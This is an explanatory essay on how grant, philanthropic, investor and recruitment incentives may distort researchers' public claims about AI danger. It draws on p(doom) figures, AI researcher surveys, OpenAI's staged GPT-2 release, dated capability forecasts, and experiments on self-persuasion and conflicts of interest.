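# How funding and recruitment incentives shape researchers' public claims about AI danger

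## Who pays for AI research and what they hear in return

Research on artificial intelligence is expensive, and researchers rarely pay for it themselves. Grant agencies, philanthropic donors and investors provide the money. Researchers also depend on recruits for labour and on journalists for attention. All five groups decide whether to give their support based partly on what researchers tell them about what AI can do and how dangerous it is. Critics say this arrangement distorts what researchers say. Some accuse researchers and companies of exaggerating the danger to attract money, while others accuse them of playing it down for the same reason.

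Many of the people debating AI danger work for frontier labs or AI safety organisations. Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that build the most capable AI models. AI safety organisations, usually nonprofits, work to reduce severe risks from AI. The labs also employ safety researchers, so some of the most prominent warnings about AI come from people at companies that sell it.

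### Promises, warnings and reassurances

A capability promise is a public claim that a system can do something valuable or soon will. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a large US grant agency, makes a typical one in its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), where it writes of harnessing AI "to power scientific discovery, innovation, and economic growth".

A danger warning is a public claim that AI causes or may cause serious harm, up to human extinction. For example, Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

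A reassurance is a public claim that a feared harm is unlikely, distant or under control. SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative* (2026), an account of a press briefing, includes one from Senén Barro, who directs an AI research centre at the University of Santiago de Compostela. He saw "no basis for claiming" that humanity is on the brink of an existential risk.

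Barro immediately added that AI is now capable enough to worry about because of cybersecurity and weak regulation. People often offer reassurance about one harm while warning about another. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects to apocalyptic talk but also warns of danger, arguing that such talk draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons.

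### p(doom)

Some warnings about AI include a p(doom), the speaker's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data support these figures and that a percentage makes a wild claim seem authoritative. The figures are indeed beliefs rather than measurements, and Axios notes that when people at a lab say 10%, it can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent.

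The figures are also hard to compare. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites two of the higher ones, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the result of a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. Next to the numbers that Axios collected, they look like this:

| Who | Figure | Outcome | Time limit or condition | Source |
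|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | human extinction | within the next decade | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel-winning AI pioneer | 10–20% | human extinction | none stated | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none stated | Axios |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | about 50% | human extinction | none stated | Klainerman |
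| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% (as reported) | human extinction | within three years, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | Klainerman |
| Median of 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | none stated | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |

Williams's 70%, the most striking figure, is conditional on there being no slowdown. Someone who gave a slowdown even odds and thought it would remove the danger entirely could accept that figure and still have an overall p(doom) of 35%. Time limits also get lost. Hubinger wrote about the next decade, but Shendruk restates this as a chance of destruction by 2030.

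A speaker can also choose which average from the survey to quote. The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave much higher figures. "Researchers put the risk at 16%" and "half of researchers put it at 5% or less" both describe the same answers. The results also depend heavily on who is asked. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard in 2026, the audience's mean answer to a similar question was 50.5%. Part of that gap is probably a selection effect, which is a difference between the people one hears from and the whole field, caused by who turns up, gets hired, gets funded or gets quoted. The Harvard question was worded slightly differently and asked more than two years later, so selection may not explain all of the gap.

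### What each payer looks for

A grant agency awards public money to written proposals, usually before the work exists, so applicants have to say what the work will achieve. NSF told Congress in April 2026 that it had reviewed its whole portfolio to make sure that public investments "translate into strategic advantage". It asked for $655 million for AI out of a total of $4.9 billion. Scientific American reported that federal science funding overall is set to fall in 2027, while the government has pledged $5 billion to promote AI in science. A chemist looking for funding therefore has a reason to promise something about AI and chemistry. But the government also funds work motivated by AI's dangers. The National Science and Technology Council's *FY26 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2026), the White House's annual account of federal computing research, includes AI security and resilience among the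 work that agencies fund.

Philanthropic donors to AI safety tend to ask how important a problem is and how few other people are working on it. This test favours danger warnings, since a small problem, or one that others are already handling, does not pass. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of who gives what, notes that Coefficient Giving, the largest donor, automatically filters out submissions to one current call if they are unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. A project that set out to show that some feared catastrophe is unlikely could in principle get through that filter, but it is unclear whether many people would think to propose one.

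Donors have different priorities, and even a single donor's priorities can be mixed. An earlier edition of the digest, *AI safety funder bulletin*, describes Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, as focused mainly on beneficial AI and on accelerating what AI can do, with some grants for safety research. An academic could seek its funding by emphasizing either AI's promise or its dangers. The OpenAI Foundation, which is expected to be among the larger donors to AI safety in 2026, also owns a large stake in OpenAI.

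Investors want future revenue, and promises about AI capabilities appeal directly to that. Analysts try to value a company on its revenues, customers and financial results, according to the *Updated Investor Bulletin* from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator. Warnings about danger have a less obvious effect on share prices. They could put buyers off. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount Anthropic's stock simply because it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against the long-term benefit of humanity. But warnings could also work as advertising. Ramón López de Mántaras, founder of a Spanish AI research institute, argued at the SMC Spain briefing that describing models as autonomous and very powerful exaggerates the technology's reach to investors and customers.

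Recruits weigh a lab's mission against its pay. A lab can offer the same person both the chance to build the most capable AI systems in the world and the chance to stop such systems from doing harm. Some researchers who study AI's present social harms resent the second offer. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) record these researchers' complaints that people who worry about extinction have been better at recruiting college students, and that talk of extinction helps to staff the corporations that cause harm now.

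A single event can make both warnings and reassurances about AI newsworthy. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning that drew more than 110 million views. Two days later Zeteo published *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), a list of nine experts who think AI could kill everyone. Within a fortnight The Intercept had published Lennard's rebuttal, and SMC Spain had given reporters a panel that included Barro and López de Mántaras. Reassurances have a harder time getting coverage when nobody has just contradicted them.

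### What a company must disclose when it lists

An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares to the general public. In the United States, the company must first file a registration statement with the SEC. Its main part is the prospectus, a legal document that the company must give to prospective buyers. The SEC's *What is a Registration Statement?* (2024) lists the required contents, which include the company's business operations, financial condition, results, risk factors, management and audited accounts, along with any other information needed to avoid misleading readers. SEC staff review the filing and often have the company revise it. They do not judge whether the shares are a good investment, and their clearance does not guarantee that the disclosure is complete or accurate. The company and those who helped prepare the filing are responsible for its completeness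 and accuracy.

The rule on risk factors, reproduced in FindLaw's *(Item 105) Risk factors* (2025), requires companies to discuss the material factors that make the investment "speculative or risky" and explain how each one affects the company or its shares. Because the duty is to investors, a harm to the public belongs in the prospectus only so far as it could cost shareholders money. This is why two writers could describe Anthropic's prospectus so differently. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, picked out its reference to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", while Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that it contains so little about risks to people other than investors.

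Companies are also more guarded in a prospectus than in interviews or social media posts. In *Top five common S-1 pitfalls* (2025), the law firm Cooley tells companies to avoid exaggeration and hyperbole because regulators and investors will keep checking the published claims. That caution applies most to promises and less to listed risks, since omitting a risk that later comes true is likely to get a company into trouble, while including an unnecessary one mostly tires readers.

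### How much money each source moves

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and the market valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion by the end of the day (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The table lists the exact sum raised (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026) next to the latest figures for public and philanthropic money.

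| Payer | Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | $81.3 billion | one company's IPO, November 2026 | CBS News |
| Government | just over $2.8 billion | US federal request for AI research and development, fiscal year 2026 | National Science and Technology Council |
| Philanthropic donors | about $1.85 billion | expected AI safety giving by 13 funders in 2026 | Manifund |

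These comparisons are rough. The federal figure is a request, and agencies usually spend more than they request; the estimate for fiscal year 2025 was about $4.2 billion. The philanthropic figure is a sum of best guesses and includes some money twice, because funders give through one another. It is also more than three times the equivalent sum for 2025, which was about $0.57 billion. No plausible correction would close the gap, since one company raised more than forty times as much in a single share sale as the donors expect to give to AI safety in a year.

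The forty-to-one ratio of investment to philanthropy is a poor measure of investors' influence on what researchers say, because much of a lab's money goes on computers. Mills puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $750 billion. A payer's influence on a speaker should also depend on how hard the payer would be to replace. Coefficient Giving alone accounts for more than half of the expected philanthropic total, so a small nonprofit that lost its support might have few other places to go. A well-known researcher at a frontier lab could probably find another job within weeks.

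### Two accusations and one question

Accusations that people warn about AI danger for money were widespread in the autumn of 2026. Axios reported that many people took Hubinger's post, published weeks before the IPO, for either a communications blunder or "a calculated dose of fear marketing". López de Mántaras saw marketing, distraction and an attempt to dodge responsibility. In a post that Zeteo reproduced, Coxon denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt. He said that, if anything, many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press "to sound sensible", while he hears the same people express fear.

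The sceptics also have interests. Barro told the briefing that academic research has fallen behind cutting-edge AI because of a lack of public investment. He may well be right, but he works in a sector that would receive the investment. The warnings don't come only from people who have shares to sell or rely on donors. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

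Nearly everyone in this argument, then, has a conflict of interest, meaning that they gain or lose depending on what their audience believes. This alone does not show bias, which would require showing that payment moves claims away from the evidence. An exaggeration here means a claim stronger than the speaker's evidence supported at the time, even if the speaker believed it.

Whether AI is dangerous is a separate question from whether researchers represent their evidence accurately. Suppose a researcher has evidence for a 10% risk of catastrophe but announces 70% because the higher number brings in grants. The researcher has exaggerated, even if the catastrophe then happens. Another researcher who has the same evidence and tells investors that the risk is negligible has understated it, even if nothing ever goes wrong.

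## How to tell whether a claim was exaggerated

Exaggeration means claiming more than one's evidence supports. It is easy to confuse with error, lying and honest disagreement. If a forecaster with good data gives rain a 90% chance and the day stays dry, that is an error or just bad luck, and it would be unfair to call the forecast exaggerated.

Exaggeration differs from lying in that the speaker may believe the claim. It is harder to distinguish from honest disagreement. The evidence about what AI will do in twenty years is so thin that two careful people could study all of it and put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and 20% without either of them exaggerating. Someone who says 95%, or that there is no risk at all, has much more to justify.

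### Four yardsticks

The easiest way to check a claim is to compare it with what later happened. This works best for promises with a deadline, such as the Human Brain Project's promise to simulate a human brain. But a claim can turn out right by luck, and the comparison is especially unreliable for warnings, because people may prevent the harm they were warned about. Programmers spent years fixing software before the year 2000, and little went wrong when it arrived, but people still argue about whether the alarm was justified.

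In principle, the best way to tell whether a claim was exaggerated is to compare it with the evidence available at the time, since the definition refers to that evidence. But a frontier lab's evidence often consists of unpublished tests on an unreleased model, so outsiders have only the announcement. Even people who can see all the evidence may disagree about how strong a claim it supports.

A third test is to compare the claim with what the speaker said in private. If an executive tells reporters that the risk is 20% and tells friends that it is 2%, at least one of the figures misstates the executive's view. Jacob Coxon makes this comparison to accuse senior lab staff of understatement, complaining that they sound calmer in the press than among colleagues. But outsiders rarely see private remarks, and the ones that leak are unlikely to be typical. Speakers may also adjust what they say in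 private to suit their colleagues' opinions. And the comparison can't identify people who have come to believe their own exaggerations.

Finally, one can compare a claim with the median view of the field. This quickly exposes speakers who present an unusual opinion as the consensus. It is a poor guide to whether the opinion is justified, because the speaker may know something that the median researcher does not, and because the field's researchers also have interests that may bias the median view.

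### GPT-2, February to November 2019

OpenAI's release of the language model GPT-2 is a good test case because it took nine months and left a public record. *Better language models and their implications*, which OpenAI published on 14 February 2019, describes a model that was trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word and could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model, about 8% of the full size, but withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset. It said it feared that people might use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, produce abusive or faked social media posts, and automate spam and phishing.

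OpenAI hedged heavily in the announcement. It called the decision an experiment, wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It disclosed that it had chosen the sample texts by hand and that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI ended the original post with a note that it was hiring.

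Many researchers were scornful. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, posted a mocking tweet, which The Next Web reported. A post on the blog Approximately Correct, reproduced by Zeus News, complained of a "puffy press release" after which the world "promptly lost its mind". EFF, a digital rights group, objected that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without backing them up and had given journalists early access. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), a former OpenAI intern described the theory that the company had withheld the model to win coverage. He also recalled searching the output of a similar system in late 2016 for a single sentence that sounded plausible in context, and being shocked by how much better GPT-2 was.

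People were judging two different claims, which was part of the problem. The headlines described an AI too dangerous to release, while OpenAI had written that it was concerned about misuse and unsure what to do about it. The press was mostly responsible for the stronger claim, although OpenAI had briefed selected reporters under embargo and could reasonably have expected some headlines.

The outcome suggests that the warning was exaggerated, but less strongly than it first appears to. OpenAI released a medium-sized version in May, a larger one in August and the full model in November, when it announced that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The full model had not been public in the nine months between the warning and that announcement, so few people had had the chance to misuse it, and OpenAI conceded that it could not know of every threat. Readers found the August version's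 text almost as credible as the full model's (6.72 out of 10 against 6.91), but that version had been public for only a few months.

Whether a claim seems exaggerated also depends on when it is judged. OpenAI's February warning was about large language models in general, and OpenAI expected the concerns to grow. Someone judging the warning in November 2019 would probably have called it a false alarm. Language models have since become common tools for writing spam and phishing messages, so someone judging it today could call it early.

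In February, OpenAI could show that GPT-2 wrote fluent text, but it had published no test of whether that text fooled anyone. In August, OpenAI's six-month follow-up described research at Cornell in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A human had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist presumably would. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute then showed that they could adapt the model to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. The February warning went somewhat beyond the evidence published at the time, but it was hedged enough that the gap was small, whereas calling the model "too dangerous to release" would have needed far more evidence.

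Critics in 2019 had no internal messages to compare with the announcement, so they inferred a motive from the embargo and the publicity. That kind of inference is weak, since a sincerely worried company might also have wanted reporters to cover its concerns.

Some of the field evidently took OpenAI's concern about releasing GPT-2 more seriously than the public ridicule suggested. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described a largely negative reaction among academics, though he did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model. But nobody surveyed the field, and the people who joked about the announcement weren't a random sample of it. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model at the time. By August 2019, more than five groups had told OpenAI that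 they had replicated GPT-2, but none had publicly released a full-size model. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, and the Allen Institute for AI had explicitly adopted staged releases like OpenAI's.

OpenAI's written warning seems at most mildly exaggerated, but the version that reached the public was badly exaggerated. The case matters because labs still withhold models on safety grounds, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

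### Three forecasts with dates on them

Dario Amodei co-authored the GPT-2 announcement. By 2025 he was running Anthropic and making forecasts that are easier to check, because they included numbers and deadlines.

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that he expected AI to be writing "90 percent of the code" in "three to six months", and that in twelve months it might be writing "essentially all of the code". The first deadline fell between June and September 2025, and the second in March 2026.

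Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant all code written everywhere, his first forecast, of 90% by September 2025, almost certainly failed. Google's chief executive told investors that April that well over 30% of the company's new code involved AI suggestions, and the rest of the world is very unlikely to have reached 90% by September. In October 2025 Amodei said that the forecast had come true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it works with. As of late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading labs. The forecast was right about the direction and about some unusually keen users, but too early for everyone else. Saying in advance whose code he was counting would have prevented most of the argument.

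The second forecast appeared in Axios in May 2025. The outlet paraphrased Amodei as warning that AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. That window opened in May 2026 and closes in May 2030, so it is too soon to judge the forecast. The early signs are mixed. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America, well below 10%. The same month, Axios covered a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. The report attributed the gap to people never being hired and named AI as a possible cause.

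A forecast without a probability is very hard to prove wrong, so Amodei's use of "could" is a bigger problem than the long window. If unemployment is still 4% in 2030, he can truthfully reply that he only said it could happen.

Errors in the sceptical direction can be just as large. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked published AI researchers in October 2023 when AI would be able to do various tasks. One task was to take a list of long-standing unsolved mathematical problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and solve one without further human input. In the combined forecast, the chance of AI being able to do this did not reach 50% until after 2047.

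The mathematical results took less than three years. The Decoder reported that in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, was proved with AI. The researchers' even-odds date was more than twenty years too late, while Amodei's coding forecast seems to have been too early by a much smaller margin.

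The researchers were probably not exaggerating, though. They answered anonymously and had little to gain from sounding cautious. Their evidence also supported caution. In April 2024, a prominent annual review of AI progress still reported that AI trailed humans at competition mathematics. Three months later, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. However, the researchers' forecasts contradicted each other, which is a warning sign. In the same survey, they gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, which would have to include the mathematics problem they expected to take longer.

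### Why one outcome settles so little

The researchers who gave even odds of a breakthrough by a certain date also allowed for an earlier one, so the early breakthrough that occurred does not refute their forecast. Warnings are hard to check for the same reason. Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Humanity's survival to 2036 would not refute him, because a 10% chance of extinction leaves a 90% chance of survival.

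Suppose one researcher puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 10% and another puts it at 1%. Survival would be only slight evidence against the first researcher, because they gave it a 90% chance and the second gave it 99%, which favours the second by a factor of just 1.1. Extinction would favour the first by a factor of 10, but nobody would be left to compare the forecasts.

We can learn more from many forecasts by the same person than from one. A forecaster is well calibrated if events she calls 10% likely happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. With only ten independent forecasts at 10%, there is a 35% chance that none of the events occurs even if every probability was right. With a hundred, we would expect about ten events, and anything from four to sixteen would be unremarkable. If none occurred, the forecaster would almost certainly have been overstating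 the risk, since a calibrated forecaster would have less than a 1 in 30,000 chance of that result. If thirty occurred, she would have been understating it.

Forecasts about AI are rarely independent of one another. Ten forecasts that all depend on how fast language models improve will tend to be right or wrong together, so they carry much less information than ten unrelated ones. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without telling anyone anything new, by giving the historical average for every question. No one has a record of forecasting human extinction, and a good record on next year's products may not carry over to it.

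Shorter-term forecasts are still worth collecting, as forecasting tournaments do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports some from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count as restricting an initial release because both models were already out. If the organisers had not written that rule down beforehand, people could easily have argued over whether the experts had been right.

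### What AI researchers think

Critics often accuse a speaker of departing from the field's views. They usually have one of two surveys in mind, and the surveys appear to contradict each other.

The widely quoted figure of 5% for extinction comes from the AI Impacts survey by Grace and colleagues. The team emailed everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. It had 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 responses, or 15%. It offered respondents $50 each, and the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views about risk would have less reason to opt in or out.

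Everyone was asked how good or bad advanced AI would be in the long run, assuming that machines will eventually outperform people at every task. Each person was then randomly assigned one of three questions about extinction. The answers were as follows.

| Outcome in the question | Answers | Median | Share who said 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run result, such as human extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
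| AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, because humans cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same as the second row, but within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The third row was higher than the second, presumably because naming a mechanism makes the outcome easier to imagine. It should have been lower, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Other changes of wording had larger effects. The even-odds date was 2047 when the team asked about machines that could do every task, but 2116 when it asked about every occupation.

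An extreme case comes from a different survey, of college graduates who were not AI experts. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) reports that their median answer on human extinction by 2100 was 5% when the question asked for a percentage. When it asked for odds and gave examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, doubts that her respondents had such tiny numbers in mind. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she points out that someone who means 0.0001% and wants to enter a whole number would naturally enter 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would enter 5. This seems right, but researchers, too, might give lower figures if they saw the lightning example first.

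Critics also object to the survey's funders, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on catastrophic risk from AI. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. He had read them and declined to take part. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted participating because the questions did not specify how extinction would happen.

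Grace replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anybody. She adds that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on payments that reduce bias and then introduce bias on purpose. The second point is persuasive, but the first is less persuasive, since the money is presumably easy to find partly because these funders want to know the answer. My guess is that the funders influence which question gets asked much more than they influence the answers.

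Dietterich's refusal points to a more serious worry. If researchers who find the subject silly tend to decline, those who respond will be more alarmed than researchers as a whole. A reader raised this objection to Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) as soon as the results appeared. The best evidence against a large effect is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. They are unlikely to have taken part to sound an alarm. Those who had thought about it a lot had a median of 9%, though it is unclear whether thinking about it made them more concerned or they thought about it because they were already concerned.

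In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found the same puzzle in a much smaller sample of 111 experts. The least concerned were the least familiar with basic ideas from AI safety. In the survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which are consistent with each other.

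The other large survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), comes from University College London. In the summer of 2024 the team invited 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers, offering no payment, and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of those invited. They criticise the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and instead asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%. Only 3.4% named existential risk, 4.0% named alignment and control (keeping AI in line with human wishes), and 5.1% named hype.

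In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, a member of the team, answers "Our survey suggests not". That is stronger than the evidence allows, because the survey asked for one worry and people can have several. A homeowner asked what worries her most about her house will probably mention the damp or the mortgage, but she may also think there is a small chance of a fire and pay for insurance against it.

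The AI Impacts survey shows the same pattern. In it, 86% of respondents said the spread of false information deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, a higher share than for any other problem on the list. The median respondent still put the chance of extinction or something similar at 5% or more. A researcher who thinks AI is almost certain to spread misinformation and has a 1 in 20 chance of ending human civilisation could honestly give the first answer to the London team and the second to AI Impacts.

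## How money and approval change what people say

Researchers gain little by slanting their answers to an anonymous survey, but they may gain a good deal by slanting what they say in public to the people who fund or employ them. Payment can push their public claims away from the evidence in three ways. Researchers can deliberately misstate their beliefs, they can come to believe what they are rewarded for saying (self-persuasion), or funders and employers can select people who already hold the convenient belief (a selection effect).

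Suppose a donor prefers to fund people who think AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and three of its grantees say 20% in public. Ann privately thinks the risk is 5%. Ben thought it was 5% when he applied, but after two years of writing about the danger he sincerely believes it is 20%. Carla already believed it was 20% as a graduate student, which is why the donor chose her.

The three would respond differently if the donor stopped paying. Ann would immediately go back to 5% or adopt whatever estimate her next funder prefers. Ben would drift back slowly, if at all, because he doesn't know that the money changed his estimate. Carla would keep saying 20%, although she might reach fewer people without the grant. People like Ann, Ben and Carla could also work for a company that prefers to hear that the risk is negligible.

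### When the payment stops

In *Removing Commissions Does not Restore Impartial Advice*, the economists Chen and Gesche (2016) tested what happens to investment advice when a payment ends. Advisers looked at three risky investments and recommended one to a client who did not know the odds. Only people who enjoy risk should want the riskiest option. More than half of the advisers who could earn a small bonus by recommending it did so, compared with almost none in a control group without the bonus.

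The advisers then chose an investment for themselves and advised a second client, this time with no bonus on offer. Those who had previously been offered the bonus were almost three times as likely as the control group to choose the riskiest option for themselves. 30% of them still recommended it to the client, while almost nobody in the control group did.

At least two-fifths of the biased advice therefore stopped when the bonus did, as it would if those advisers had been acting like Ann. The rest looks more like Ben's behavior. Chen and Gesche argue that changing a recommendation would have meant admitting that the bonus had bought the first one, so advisers who disliked that idea persuaded themselves that the risky option was good. Selection can't explain the result, because the control group shows what similar people do without a bonus. But the experiment involved only 99 people and a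 single small payment, so we can infer little from it about how long the effect would last after a career of such payments.

The result makes it harder to interpret what people say after they leave a job. If a former lab employee keeps repeating the company's view, that is only modest evidence that the view was well founded, because people who have talked themselves into a view also keep repeating it. If what they say changes abruptly when they leave, that is better evidence of what they had been holding back, unless the new employer also prefers a particular view.

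### Believing what one has to argue

The cleanest experiments on self-persuasion pay people for accurate private answers, so they have no reason to lie. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, gave 288 people an intelligence test. They told half of them that they could earn €15 by convincing other participants, face to face, that they had done well. Before the conversations, everyone privately estimated their chance of having scored in the top two of a group of four. Those told about the €15 gave an average estimate of 62.0%, compared with 57.8% for the rest. The average should have been 50%, so both groups were overconfident.

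This difference is no longer statistically significant without one unusually modest person in the control group. However, a repeat with 400 people found a larger difference of 6.4 percentage points, so the effect is probably real.

Overconfidence also seems to help people persuade others. Schwardmann and van der Weele gave the persuaders partly random feedback on their scores, which made some of them more confident for no good reason. Each extra point of private confidence raised listeners' estimates of the speaker's performance by about a third of a point. The effect did not appear among listeners who had taken a short tutorial in spotting lies, although the researchers had expected it to be larger in that group.

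Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) independently found a similar pattern. In their experiment, people who expected to persuade others overestimated their own performance, and when they could gather information about it, they searched in ways that tended to bring good news. The biased search is probably the more important finding for researchers, who spend much of their time deciding what to read and which experiments to run.

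People flatter themselves about their intelligence anyway. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) tested whether they also deceive themselves about external facts, using 473 competitive debaters at four international tournaments. The organisers assign each team a side at random and give it 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the debate, the researchers paid the debaters to estimate accurately how likely various factual statements were to be true. One statement was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 poll thought the Schengen Area, Europe's passport-free zone, had more disadvantages than advantages for Britain.

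The two groups of debaters agreed on average before they knew which side they would argue. After 15 minutes of preparation they were about 7 percentage points apart, each leaning towards the facts that helped its case. They were also 6 points apart on which side would win the same debate in other rooms, where their own skill made no difference.

The gap was stubborn:

- After an hour of hearing the other side's arguments, the debaters were still 5 points apart on the facts.
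- About 80% of that remaining gap was still there the next day.
- A prize for accuracy of €50 instead of €5 made no clear difference.
- More experienced debaters had about half the gap on facts, but were just as partial about who would win.

The tournament judges predicted the gap in advance and overestimated its size, so people in debating know about the bias and have it anyway. It seems to arise partly because debaters spend their preparation time looking for arguments for their own side, then fail to allow for this when they judge the facts. Someone who spends every day listing ways AI could go wrong, or things it could do for customers, has the same problem.

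Both sides moved by similar amounts, so a gap of 7 points between them means that each person moved about 3.5 points on average. Schwardmann and colleagues calculate that their effects were about a fifth as large as the average in earlier laboratory studies, and suggest that journals' preference for striking results may have inflated the earlier figures. A shift of 3.5 points could turn a p(doom) of 10% into 13% or 14%, but it couldn't explain why one researcher says 1% and another says 70%. Years of arguing for one side might have a much larger effect than 15 minutes, but an experiment that tested this by assigning people to careers at random would be hard to run.

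### Working for one side

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) studied people who simply worked for somebody with a preference, unlike debaters, who want to win, or the advisers in the bonus experiment, who wanted money. Participants in groups of four played the buyer of a company, the seller, and an agent for each. Everyone read the same file on the company, which a panel of eight accounting and finance professors had valued at $14 million.

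After advising their clients, the agents gave a valuation that only the experimenters would see. The experimenters told them to be impartial and offered an extra $3 for coming within $3 million of the professors' figure. Sellers' agents still gave an average of $17.6 million, and buyers' agents gave an average of $9.8 million.

How the agents were paid made little difference. Some received a share of their client's gains, some hoped for a reward the client could give afterwards, and some received a flat $9 whatever happened. Agents on the flat fee had nothing to gain from a biased private valuation, yet their valuations also leaned towards their clients. Moore and colleagues conclude that accountability to a partisan influenced private beliefs more than money did. But with only 56 agents spread over six combinations of role and pay, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect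 of pay, so it is safer to conclude only that people can become biased without a commission.

The agents were also poor judges of their own bias. Sellers' agents thought their role had raised their valuations by $0.89 million, and buyers' agents thought theirs had lowered them by $0.13 million. Together, these estimates account for about $1 million of the nearly $8 million gap. In a later version, in which every agent had a flat fee, 57% of agents bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% of the valuations were that close.

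Professional training may not help much. Moore and colleagues also gave five ambiguous accounting cases to 139 auditors from one of the largest American firms. Auditors who read that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who read that they were working for an outside investor. This gap appeared even though the client was imaginary and many of the auditors were on their guard, having recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after a criminal conviction. An earlier paper, *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006), calls the general process "moral seduction" because professionals often don't notice how much a conflict of interest has changed their judgment.

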